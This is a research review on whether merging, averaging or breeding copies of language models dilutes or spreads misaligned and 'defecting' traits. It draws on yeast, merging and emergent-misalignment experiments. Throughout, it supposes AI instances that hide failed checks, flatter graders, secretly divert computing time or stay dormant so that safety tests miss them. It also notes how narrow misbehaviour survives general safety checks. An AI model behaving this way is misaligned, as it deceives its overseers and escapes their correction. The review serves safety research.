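Yeast can also evolve to exploit a measurement. McDonald describes an experiment in which researchers used a machine to select the brightest fluorescent yeast cells every 24 hours. They expected changes in gene expression to evolve, but the cells began to form clumps, which the machine registered as brighter. Sex would not have corrected the flaw in this test and might well have helped the clumping evolve faster.

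Population size also matters. Exchange could help a yeast population with an effective size of 100,000 purge a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.05%, but a defecting trait that lowered fitness by the same amount would be nearly neutral among a thousand instances, even with free exchange.

Because yeast cells inherit genes whole, these results say little about whether averaging weights would remove a defecting trait.

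The timing of exchange may be the most useful part of the yeast experiments to apply to AI copies. Suppose a defecting trait spreads as efficiently as VDE in each round of exchange but lowers its carriers' copying rate by 1% per generation. If rounds are 90 generations apart, selection cuts the trait to about 40% of its previous frequency between rounds. The next round multiplies what is left by only about 1.39, so the trait dies out. If rounds are 10 generations apart, selection removes less than 10% between them, and the trait spreads. The trait can spread only if rounds are less than about 33 generations apart. Yet in yeast, a round every 90 generations was apparently enough to separate harmful mutations from beneficial ones. Occasional exchange might therefore help an operator purge many harmful traits without spreading a self-copying trait that slows its carriers' copying.

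This works only if the trait puts the instances that carry it at a disadvantage in selection. A trait with no such disadvantage would spread from 1% of instances to more than half in about 14 rounds on either schedule, so longer gaps would only give the operator more time to find it.

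## Experiments that breed language models by merging weights

When an operator averages the weights of several models, the new model gets a fraction of every change that any parent had, whereas a yeast spore inherits each gene whole or not at all. Averaging is close to the blending inheritance in Jenkin's argument against Darwin. A change present in only one of N parents has 1/N of its strength in the average, so an operator with one defector among a hundred instances might hope to dilute the defection away.

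However, dilution alone doesn't make a rare trait less likely to survive. Gilestro proves this for a simplified learner whose knowledge is a list of items, each with some probability of appearing in its output. A child model trains on a fixed number of outputs, either from one parent picked at random or from the pooled output of all N parents. A rare item is equally likely to reach the child either way. Pooling makes the item N times more likely to be present in the source the child samples from, but also N times less frequent there, and the two effects cancel.

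Suppose one of ten parents has a bad habit that appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, and the child trains on 1,000 outputs. The chance that the training data includes an example of the habit is about 1%, whether the child learns from one random parent or from the pool of all ten. If the habit instead appears in 1 of every 100 outputs, the chance is about 10% with one random parent and about 63% with the pool. Pooling therefore gives a moderately common habit a better chance of reaching the child, though usually at a tenth of its original frequency.

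The proof covers averaged outputs, and Gilestro applies it to averaged weights only by analogy.

Gilestro notes that Jenkin's argument fails, even under blending, if the same variant keeps arising. Averaging leaves the mean strength of a trait unchanged, so repeated small contributions add up. If training gives a defecting trait to 1% of instances each generation and the operator then averages all of them, every instance will have the trait at half strength after about 69 generations, unless something selects against it.

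Training on a finite sample of a parent's output also loses rare items by chance, as drift does. In Gilestro's model, adding m real examples per generation preserves about 2m/(2m + 1) of the diversity in the real data when real examples are a small minority. One example preserves about two-thirds and ten preserve about 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Keeping a particular rare item takes more real examples. If the item makes up 1 in 10,000 real examples, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of containing it.

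Gilestro also tried this with a network that draws handwritten digits. When each new network trained only on its predecessor's drawings, the number of kinds of digit fell from thirty to one within fifteen generations, but including about 10% real digits in the training data preserved all thirty. A rare defecting trait could disappear this way, along with rare skills. Real data would restore the skills it contains examples of, and would also restore the defecting trait if it contains examples of that.

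### Independent errors cancel and shared ones remain

Averaging is much better at removing errors that differ between copies. Marron, Szekely and colleagues, in *Natural averaging may complement known biological constraints in sexual reproduction’s advantages*, prove a version of this for traits such as height, which many genes influence and which offspring inherit roughly as an average. Let σ² be the variance of the trait among the parents and e the variance that copying errors add. After one generation, the variance among the offspring is

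σ² + e with one parent, and σ²/2 + e with two

The expected average of the trait stays the same in both cases. With one parent, errors accumulate over generations in a large population. With two, the variance settles at 2e, because there averaging removes as much variation as copying adds. With the simulation's settings, the standard deviation starts at 0.2 and would settle at about 0.04.

Suppose a hundred instances each pick up independent random errors during training, and a flawed reward also pushes all of them towards hoarding computing time. If behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, averaging the weights would cut the variance of the random errors to a hundredth but would not reduce the hoarding. The merged model might even look more reliable than any of its parents.

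Marron and colleagues illustrate both effects by repeatedly copying an image of the word "TEACHING". In each generation, eight new images replaced the old ones, and every copy added random noise. When each image had two parents, an image-recognition model could still read the word after more than 70 generations. With one parent, the model could no longer read it by generation 40. But the two-parent images had also acquired new shared features by then, including a light circle inside the C and a third vertical line in the H. Once an error became common, it persisted just as the original letters did. These runs were illustrative and lacked detailed statistics. The underlying model also has no selection and assumes that each gene contributes independently.

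### Merged specialists against their parents

Gilestro tested how dilution affects useful skills in language models. For each base model, Gilestro trained three adapters, one on list puzzles, one on string puzzles and one on arithmetic, and a program marked the answers. With a base model of 0.5 billion parameters, the merged model had an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.59 for the best specialist, over five training runs. With 7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81 over three runs. The merged model combined useful variants from separate lineages, which is the Fisher–Muller effect.

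The smaller model's overall advantage was statistically clear only for TIES, which drops the parents' conflicting changes before averaging. Plain averaging came out ahead in four of the five runs. A base model from a different laboratory gave a similar result, with merging ahead in every run.

The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. At 7 billion parameters, plain averaging and the best specialist both scored 0.41. Routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the one trained for it, scored 0.50. With the other laboratory's model, averaging scored 0.17 and routing scored 0.33. Gilestro attributes the gap to headroom, the difference between the average's score and what the specialists could achieve together. On the easy tasks, the larger base model already had much of the ability, so weakening the adapters did little harm.

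Defecting traits may vary in the same way. Averaging should weaken a trait that took extensive training to produce more than one the base model nearly had already. If a small change to the weights is enough to make a model flatter its graders, an adapter averaged in at one-third weight might still have that effect. Routing would leave a defecting specialist at full strength, but it would answer only the questions routed to it. Gilestro did not test either method on defecting traits.

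### Six generations of merging

To see what happens when the offspring of a merge become parents themselves, Gilestro ran three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. In each generation, every lineage continued training its parent's adapter on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of old ones. The six skills included answering science questions, finding passages in a text and working out what a pronoun refers to. Each lineage learned them in a different order, so early on a partner could have several skills that the lineage hadn't yet learned, but by the end it had no new ones.

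Different versions of the population followed different merging rules. Whenever a lineage merged, Gilestro tried three mixing ratios and used separate validation questions to choose among them. The results below are final accuracies across all six skills, from three training runs.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.792 |
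| Merge for three generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a contemporary from another lineage | 0.27 |

For three generations, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary scored about as well as lineages that never merged. Their score then fell from 0.65 to 0.27, and they lost skills they had already learned. Using the models' own answers for the old examples made little difference, and the final score was 0.31.

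Optional merging led early on, at 0.68 against 0.60, but lost that lead. The share of merges that the rule rejected rose from 44% to 100%, at which point the population had stopped merging. Across two different orders of skills, rejections depended on the generation rather than on how many new skills a partner offered, which Gilestro had expected to matter. Stopping all merging after three generations worked just as well as the rule. A single model taught all six skills reached 0.80, so merging had little room to improve the final score.

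Adding selection didn't change this. When the highest-scoring lineage replaced the lowest-scoring one each generation, the condition without merging ended at 0.804 and the one with optional merging at 0.793.

Merging with an ancestor beat merging with a contemporary in every run, though it was still considerably worse than not merging. The ancestor lacked the lineage's three latest skills but had learned nothing that conflicted with them. Repeating such merges would weaken a recent defecting trait but not remove it. A half-and-half merge halves any trait acquired since the ancestor, so three merges, one per generation, reduce it to an eighth. If the merges continue, the ancestor used is itself a model with some of the trait, so the trait partly recovers and settles at about a quarter of its original strength. Merging repeatedly with one fixed, clean archive would halve the trait each time,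 but would also halve every skill acquired since the archive.

The optional rule compares scores on the six skills, so it would accept a better-scoring merge even if the model had picked up a defecting trait from its partner. An operator could add a test for defection, but the test would have to detect the trait at the strength it has after merging.

### Why some merges fail

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless network. Part of the reason, Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, is that a network's internal units can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Two networks may therefore have the same abilities in different positions, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated parts. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely avoid this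 problem because their units keep the positions they had in the base.

Song and Zheng also give a standard limit on the damage from averaging two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The average's loss exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most

(L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the second factor is the squared distance between the weights. This suggests that models become harder to merge as their weights move apart. It is only an upper limit, though. Nearby models are safe to average if L is moderate, but distant models aren't necessarily unsafe.

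Gilestro's results show how loose the limit can be. In one set of experiments, Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers, lined up their internal units and averaged their weights. Lining up the units cut the extra error caused by averaging from 0.04 to 0.001 when both networks were trained on the same task from different random starts, but the extra error stayed at about 0.50 when they were trained to give contradictory labels to the same images. As the share of contradictory labels rose from none to all, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

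Merging did no such harm to networks that had moved far apart without learning contradictory things. Gilestro trained other pairs on different classes of image for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but averaging their weights produced a network that scored 0.955.

The same was true of language models. Gilestro taught two specialists to sort in opposite directions when told to "sort this list". On these questions, the merged model scored between 0.02 and 0.16 in three runs, while each parent scored 0.23–0.25 under its own convention. When the specialists had separate tasks that did not conflict, the merged model's accuracy rose from 0.76 after they had trained for one pass through the data to 0.95 after twelve.

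Gilestro attributes the trouble to conflicting conventions, meaning that the parents answer the same kind of question in different ways. For example, one parent might answer a two-way choice with "yes" or "no" and the other with "1" or "2". A single model can't follow both conventions on the same prompt, so it must be wrong by at least one parent's standard, however close the parents' weights are.

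Conflicting conventions only partly explain the six-generation collapse. Gilestro repeated that experiment, introducing the conflicting skills in either the first two generations or the last two. The population with compulsory merging collapsed both times, and in the late-conflict version it collapsed before the conflicting skills arrived. Gilestro concludes that conflict determines how much damage a merge does, while something that grows with each generation determines when the population stops recovering. That could be the adapter's age or the number of skills in it. The experiments can't separate the two because they always rose together.

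To see whether operators could predict a bad merge, Gilestro built 39 pairs of specialist models and asked both models in each pair the same questions before merging them. The more often they disagreed, the more accuracy the merge tended to lose, with a correlation of 0.45. The distance between their weights had no detectable association with the loss. Similarity between the two models' weight changes mostly reflected shared training data. It had looked like the best predictor in an earlier version of the test, with a correlation of 0.60, but this fell to 0.03 once Gilestro added pairs that had trained on the same prompts without conflicting.

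A correlation of 0.45 is useful but far from decisive. With only 39 pairs, the differences between the predictors were not statistically significant. Gilestro cites studies in which longer specialist training made merging worse, so the finding that distance is harmless may not hold for larger models or longer training.

A defecting trait could itself be a conflicting convention, for example if one instance reports failed checks and another hides them. The merged model might report some failures and hide others, or respond incoherently, and these results give no reason to expect the honest convention to prevail. Asking both parents the same questions before merging could expose the difference, but only if some question triggers the hiding. A dormant trait causes no disagreement on ordinary questions, so the merge would look safe.

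### Scoring agents on agreement

Merging experiments need some way of deciding which models become parents. Gilestro explored a bad way of doing this in a simulation, without language models. Sixty agents each had 12 traits, and the value of a trait depended on which others accompanied it. Over 80 generations, the agents recombined and mutated, and selection acted on the score

g × true fitness + (1 − g) × agreement with the population

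When g was above zero, some of the score came from an outside check. Together with recombination and a rule that preserved diversity, this let the population get close to the best possible combination of traits. With g at zero, the population converged on a wrong answer with high agreement, even with recombination and the diversity rule. Populations without recombination got stuck on mediocre combinations, and those without the diversity rule settled too early on a worse answer.

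Gilestro points out that the failure at g = 0 follows from the simulation's design, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The simulation is still a useful warning about letting AI copies grade one another. Under such a rule, a rare defecting trait has a negative s if it makes its carriers disagree with the other instances, but a positive s once most instances have it. The rule could therefore keep a new trait rare for a long time, then protect it if a merge or a flawed round of training made it common.

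### Breeding models for benchmark scores

Most work on evolutionary merging selects models for their performance on standard tests. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates the process on a single consumer graphics card. The program proposes mixing ratios, builds the merged model, tests it and uses the best results to propose new ratios. In one example, it scored models on only 100 maths problems. At the time, about 30% of the models on a popular public leaderboard were merges.

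Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, searched for good ways to merge a fixed set of parent models. Their method chose how much each parent contributed to each layer. It produced a Japanese language model that could do mathematics and outperformed some Japanese models ten times its size.

They also tried leaving every layer's weights intact and searching for a good path through layers from different parents. Like the block-by-block merges discussed earlier, this is closer to recombination than to blending. The number of possible paths was enormous, so they fixed the order of the layers and used the search to choose which ones to include.

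Repeated merging tends to use up the variation it needs. If averaging two parents halves the variance each round and nothing replaces it, about a thousandth is left after ten rounds. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) saw a similar loss of variation in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, when they repeatedly merged the best performers descended from three models. The average score rose from 66.28 for the best original model to 68.72 in the second generation, then stopped improving. By then the top models' weight changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with correlations above 0.9. Merging in a less similar model raised the score only to 69.13 by the fifth generation.

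Hu and colleagues use weight similarity to choose partners. In their analysis of public merges, similarity predicted the size of a merge's effect better than whether the effect was good or bad, so their approach may be compatible with Gilestro's finding that similarity doesn't predict damage. There is little to gain from merging very similar parents, while dissimilar parents might have complementary skills or conflicting conventions. An operator could use weight similarity to avoid merges that would gain little, and could avoid harmful ones by checking how much the parents disagree on shared questions.

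Once the models are nearly identical, an operator who finds a weakened defecting trait in all of them can't remove it by deleting a few models.

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this loss of variation. Each test question carries a fixed amount of credit, which the models share in proportion to how well they answer it. If 15 models answer a question equally well, each gets a fifteenth of the credit, while a model that is the only one to answer a question gets all of it. When choosing a second parent, the method favours models that do well on questions the first parent does badly on. It then picks a point in the list of weights and mixes the parents in one ratio before that point and the reverse ratio after it.

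Abrantes and colleagues applied this method to a maths specialist and a web-shopping specialist. The resulting model averaged 63.49 over the two tasks, against 47.59 for the better parent. It scored only 40.16 on maths, compared with the maths specialist's 74.22, but its shopping score was about the same as the shopping specialist's. An ordinary genetic algorithm, without the competition for credit, converged on a single solution but still averaged 60.05.

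Protecting unusual models could also protect a defector. If the only model that can solve certain questions also has a defecting trait, the credit rule keeps that model as a parent and the partner rule steers other models towards merging with it. This would help the trait spread with the rare skill, although each merge might weaken both.

Selection seems to matter more than merging in at least one of these systems. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of adapters using merging, small random changes to the weights and selection on 200 test questions per task. They also had models learn from the population's best and worst members, and combined the answers of the three best models at the end. The full method improved on the best original adapter by an average of 24% over 12 datasets. In a comparison on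 three datasets, replacing selection with random choice lowered performance by 14.7%, while removing merging between generations lowered it by only 3.7%. The second figure probably understates the contribution of merging, since the starting population already consisted of merged adapters.

In this method, the parent with the higher score contributes more to the offspring. If one parent scores 0.6 and the other 0.4, the offspring gets 60% of the first parent's weight changes. A defecting trait that raises test scores would therefore have two advantages, because models with the trait would become parents more often and each would contribute more than half of the offspring's weights.

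Abrantes and colleagues suggest that models which evolve together should stay compatible, because a model that could no longer merge would stop improving and die out. They haven't tested this. Gilestro's population, in which compulsory merging collapsed, doesn't test it fairly either, because its lineages continued however badly they performed. If the idea is right, breeding would also tend to remove defecting traits that interfere with merging and leave those that merge cleanly.

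None of these experiments tracked a defecting trait, though other researchers have merged misaligned models with aligned ones directly. The closest evidence here comes from an ability that selection ignored. Abrantes and colleagues merged four image generators and scored the offspring only on Japanese captions, yet the best offspring still understood English. But three of the four original models had trained mainly on English, so the ability was common from the start. Its survival suggests that merging can preserve a widespread trait that nobody is testing for, but is little evidence of what happens to a trait that begins in one instance.

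## Experiments that merge misaligned models with aligned ones

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues warned that merging a misaligned language model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. In experiments since then, a single misaligned model has sometimes made the merged model unsafe and sometimes had almost no effect. Much depends on whether the other models share its fault, and on whether that fault is a harmful behaviour it learned or safety training it lacks.

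Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a model trains on narrow harmful data. For example, a model trained only on bad medical advice may also give harmful answers about marriage or ruling the world.

### Measuring what survives a merge

Zhou and Rodolà used four publicly released LoRA adapters. For each of two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. Each adapter causes a narrow harmful behaviour, bad advice in its own field, and a broad one that nobody trained it to cause.

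They measured the broad behaviour with eight general questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do about a difficult spouse. They measured the narrow behaviour by moving the same questions into a medical or financial setting, so that a doctor or a financial adviser wanted the quick buck. Another language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below a fixed alignment threshold. A second judge model mostly agreed with these decisions, and a person who rated 62 of the answers agreed on 90% of them.

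They then merged each misaligned adapter with a partner:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

Here ΔW₁ is the misaligned adapter's change to the base model's weights, ΔW₂ is the partner's change, and λ is the partner's share. At λ = 0.4, the merge contains 60% of the misaligned adapter's change. These shares would mean little if one adapter had made much larger changes than the other, so in most of the experiments with benign partners, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner's change to have the same norm (overall size) as the misaligned adapter's in each part of the network.

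The benign partner was an adapter trained on an unrelated, harmless task. A separate experiment merged the medical and financial adapters for the same base model. These adapters had learned different narrow behaviours but shared the broad one.

### One carrier or two

The table shows how much broad misalignment survived. With a benign partner, the percentages are relative to the undiluted medical adapter. With a misaligned partner, they are relative to the weighted average of the two parents.

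| Partner's share λ | Adapter's change still present | Benign partner, Qwen | Benign partner, Llama | Misaligned partner, Qwen | Misaligned partner, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 62% | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 37% | 19% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 91% |

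Merging a misaligned model equally with a benign one left about 1% of the broad misalignment, far less than the half that simple blending inheritance would predict. Judging by these figures, the broad behaviour should disappear completely if only one parent in ten had the trait, though every instance would keep a weakened form of the weight change.

Merging gave almost no protection when both parents were misaligned, with 83% to 96% of the trait surviving at every mixing ratio. Zhou and Rodolà cite earlier work in which different harmful data sets produced misalignment along similar directions in a model's internal activity. Two half-strength changes in the same direction would add up to roughly one full-strength change, which fits these results. Averaging also preserved shared errors in the images that Marron and colleagues copied.

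If the same curves held for merges of ten equally weighted parents, a merged model with five carriers would show about 1% of the broad misalignment. With eight carriers, it would show 62% on Qwen or 45% on Llama. Averaging would work a bit like a majority vote, suppressing a trait that few parents have and giving every instance a trait that most parents have. With eight carriers, shuffling whole adapters would instead leave about a fifth of the instances without the trait, and selection could favour those.

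The tipping point differs between adapters. When Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters with random weight changes at λ = 0.25, the Qwen medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and the Qwen financial adapter kept 87%.

### Broad misalignment fades before the narrow kind

When merged with a benign partner at λ = 0.4, the Qwen medical adapter kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give misaligned answers to medical questions. Zhou and Rodolà made 28 such comparisons, using four adapters and seven mixing ratios. The narrow behaviour persisted significantly more than the broad misalignment in 22 of them and significantly less in none. Most of the six inconclusive comparisons were at the mildest dilution, where little had changed, or at the strongest, where both behaviours had nearly disappeared.

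This makes general safety questions a poor test of a merged model. Someone who merged a suspect adapter with a benign one could ask about spouses and making money quickly, get acceptable answers, and then deploy a model that still gives dangerous medical advice. A better test would use questions from the field where the adapter learned its bad behaviour, but that requires knowing the field. With a defecting trait, the narrow behaviour that remains after merging might be hiding failed checks in one kind of coding task.

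The behaviours faded in the same order when Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test on Llama with a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as the benign partners. The narrow behaviour again lasted significantly longer in 22 of 28 comparisons, with no significant reversals. Without rescaling, the mathematics adapter gave the same pattern, but a 10% share of the retrieval adapter removed both behaviours completely. A strongly aligned partner can therefore remove the misaligned behaviour of a model it is merged with, in at least some cases.

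Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they deleted random parts of each adapter's weight change without merging it with anything, the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the change left, the Qwen adapter they tested kept roughly 30% of its narrow behaviour, while no adapter kept more than about 10% of its broad behaviour. The size of the individual weight changes also mattered. In Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of them preserved 74% of the broad behaviour and 86% of the narrow, whereas keeping a random quarter preserved neither.

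Zhou and Rodolà found that DARE, a merging method that drops random weight changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, preserved about as much misalignment as plain averaging. Song and Zheng report in their survey that DARE can reduce the spread of misaligned behaviours that sit in redundant parameters. On Qwen at λ = 0.1, both DARE and plain averaging kept about 85% of the broad behaviour and of the narrow one. TIES kept 48% of the broad behaviour and 66% of the narrow, so it removed more harm overall but opened a gap between the two at a dilution where plain averaging had none.

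Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, where general misalignment withstood disturbance better than narrow misalignment. Both findings can be true, because Soligo and colleagues compared two solutions that a model can learn from harmful data, one general and one confined to the narrow field, whereas Zhou and Rodolà compared two behaviours of the same adapter.

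Narrow and broad misalignment can also be separated during training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before broad misalignment appears, and that stopping early usually avoids broad misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. Diluting an adapter may partly undo the last stretch of its training, which would explain why broad misalignment disappears first, but this is a guess. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing other examples into the harmful training data reduced broad misalignment but left narrow misalignment about as strong as in an undefended model. Testing a model only with general questions could therefore give false reassurance even if the model has never been merged.

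### An ability that merging could not rebuild

Earlier theory suggested that exchange might join two harmless parts into a harmful pair. Zhou and Rodolà tested a related possibility, that merging could combine two models' skills into a useful ability. They used activation oracles, which are adapters that let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One parent was trained to classify this activity, the other to answer questions about the target model's system prompt, and a third oracle was trained on both tasks. The oracles were then tested on a task none of them had practised, recovering a secret word that the target model had learned to conceal.

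On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task parent exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, whatever the method or mixing ratio. The best merge still recovered 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability, after correcting for guessing, so merging had not simply broken the model.

To find out what was missing, Zhou and Rodolà chose α and β to bring αΔW₁ + βΔW₂ as close as possible to the joint oracle's weight change. The best fit captured only 37% of that change, measured by squared size. No weighted sum of the parents' weight changes can produce the remainder. A model given only the remainder never found the word, but as they added more of it to the best fit, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%. The remainder helped only in combination with the best fit, which is a strong form of epistasis.

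A defecting trait that arises only when one model trains on two tasks together might likewise fail to appear when an operator merges two single-task models. But the experiment covered only one harmless ability, and merging may produce other combinations. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can build models that are safe individually but become unsafe when merged.

### When merging dilutes safety training

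Many unsafe models lack the training that makes other models refuse harmful requests, but have no special harmful behaviour for a merge to dilute. Merging one of these with a safe model weakens the safety training instead.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged chat models with the pre-trained models they came from to correct the overconfidence that chat training produces, and also measured the effect on safety. On a test of toxic text, where higher scores are safer, the chat version of Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and its base scored 43.2. A merge with only 10% base weights scored 58.2, losing about two-thirds of the gain from chat training. The same mixture of Qwen2.5-7B lost all of the gain, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

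Scores on other tests declined little, if at all. With 10% base weights, Gemma's score for following instructions fell from 77.1 to 76.2, and its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 39.8 to 41.4. Selecting merges by benchmark scores could therefore favour a model that had lost much of its safety training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier point out that anyone can already download the base models, so the merges add little new danger. But an operator who replaced a chat model with one of these merges would have a less safe system.

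This complicates the earlier idea of merging with an ancestor to weaken a recent defecting trait, because the merge would also weaken recent safety training, possibly faster than it weakened the trait.

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to the 2024 warning. They merged a Llama-3 chat model, which gave harmful responses to 21.5% of the prompts in a safety test, with a coding model that did so for 61.25%. Four existing merging methods produced models with rates from 17.25% to 45%. They also merged a Mistral chat model with a mathematics model, whose rates were 54.75% and 46%. Three of the methods produced merges with rates between 55.75% and 63.75%, higher than either parent's. Gilestro had cautioned that averaging weights might produce behaviour outside the range of both parents in this way.

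The warning therefore holds for at least some merges with models that lack safety training, but Zhou and Rodolà's results show that merging with a benign model can suppress a model's learned misbehaviour. The Llama and Mistral experiments also used different models, tests and merging rules, so the kind of fault may explain only part of the difference in results.

The size of each parent's weight changes also matters. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B different kinds of safety training. One learned to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, with 77% accuracy. The other learned to refuse attempts to trick it into harmful answers, with an 88% refusal rate. In merges that weighted the two copies equally, the refusal rate was still 81–85%, but grading accuracy fell to 12.9% or less, below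 the 25% expected from guessing.

The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer. An "equal" merge therefore contained far more of the refusal model's training. Similarly, a lone defector whose training had changed its weights a lot could influence an average far out of proportion to its share of the models.

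The difference in training set size can't be the whole explanation, however. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on as many examples as the grading model had, and plain averaging still produced a merged model with only 10.5% accuracy at grading. The two models may also have conflicted because one answers a harmful prompt with a grade and the other with a refusal.

### Merges designed to preserve safety

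As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues used safety data when choosing how much each parent model contributes. Later methods set this contribution separately for different layers, or even individual weights.

Ma and colleagues' method, LED-Merging, first multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss on sample questions to estimate how much that weight matters for safety or for a task such as coding. It keeps the weights that matter in both the base model and the specialist, then discards any position that is important to more than one specialist. Each remaining position takes its change from a single parent, which is closer to recombination than to blending. The Llama-3 chat and coding merge gave harmful responses to 14.75% of prompts, fewer than either parent, and scored 37.8 on one coding test against the coding model's 42.7. Merging the chat model with a mathematics specialist lowered performance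 more. The merged model scored 49.9 on school mathematics problems, while both parents had scored about 80. The ordinary merging methods that gave usable answers also lost at least 20 points on these problems.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs models that have lost some of their safety during fine-tuning. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its chat version to estimate the direction in which safety training moved each layer. It then measures how closely the fine-tuned adapter's changes match that direction. Where a layer matches poorly, it mixes in the same layer from a second adapter trained on safe answers. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

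SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers, reduced harmful answers in all four models that Djuhera and colleagues tried. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the prompts in one safety test before it was fine-tuned on mathematics and 28.3% afterward. SafeMERGE cut this to 8.8%, and accuracy at mathematics stayed at about 78%. When the researchers chose layers by how far their weights had moved instead of by the direction, the harmful rate was 17.4% and accuracy fell to 42.1%. Gilestro also found distance to be a poor guide to the damage from merging.

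*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler approach that adds the weight changes from alignment training to Llama-3 models that specialise in medicine or finance. These models became substantially safer with little or no loss of skill.

Merging in more aligned models doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared 12 merging methods with three ways of mixing training data, and found that merging balanced helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness better than mixing data did. But they also found signs that noise built up as they went from merging three models to merging twelve. The merging method in that test separates the parent models' changes and then adds them together, so independent errors may not cancel as they do in an average.

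All these repairs depend on knowing in advance what safe behaviour looks like. SafeMERGE requires a trustworthy chat model and a set of safe answers, and LED-Merging requires sample questions that bring out the relevant behaviour. Their safety tests mostly count harmful responses to harmful requests. A defector that refused to help with exam fraud but secretly diverted computing time would score well on these tests, and a merge could preserve both its refusals and its defecting trait.

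### Small models and a single merge

Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether broad misalignment would also fade first if they averaged every weight in the model. The experiments with Gemma and Mistral merged whole models but did not compare broad and narrow misalignment.

Emergent misalignment may also be an unreliable stand-in for other defecting traits. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, but that much of this effect came from differences in response length. Merging with a benign model might similarly suppress misalignment by changing the model's style. Style is probably not the main cause, though, because Zhou and Rodolà's random weight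 changes, which had no learned style to pass on, also weakened the broad behaviour at least as much as the narrow.

A bigger gap is that these experiments merged models only once, and nobody then trained the merged model further, selected among its copies and merged again. The earlier calculation suggests why repeated merging matters. In it, 1% of instances acquire a trait in each generation, and the operator then averages all the instances. The table combines that calculation with the curve for Qwen and a benign partner, assuming that the curve still applies after many merges, which has not been tested.

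| Generations of training and averaging | Strength of the trait in every instance's weights | Broad misalignment the operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 50% | about 1% |
| 91 | 60% | about 10% |
| 120 | 70% | about 37% |
| 160 | 80% | about 62% |

For the first 69 generations, answers to general safety questions would show almost no sign of the trait, even as it reached half strength in every instance. By the time the behaviour became obvious, no instance without the trait would be left to copy.

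## Experiments with pooled updates and training on other models' output

Federated learning repeats much the same cycle as that last calculation: many copies train separately, and a server averages the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed it for phones, whose owners may not want to upload their photos and messages. Each phone, or client, keeps its own data, while a central server keeps one shared model. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

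1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current shared weights.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data.
3. The clients send back their new weights but not their data.
4. The server averages these weights, and the average becomes the new shared model.

Clients with more data have more influence on the new shared weights. If client k has n_k of the n training examples in a round and returns the weights w_k, the shared weights become the sum of (n_k/n) × w_k over all the clients in that round.

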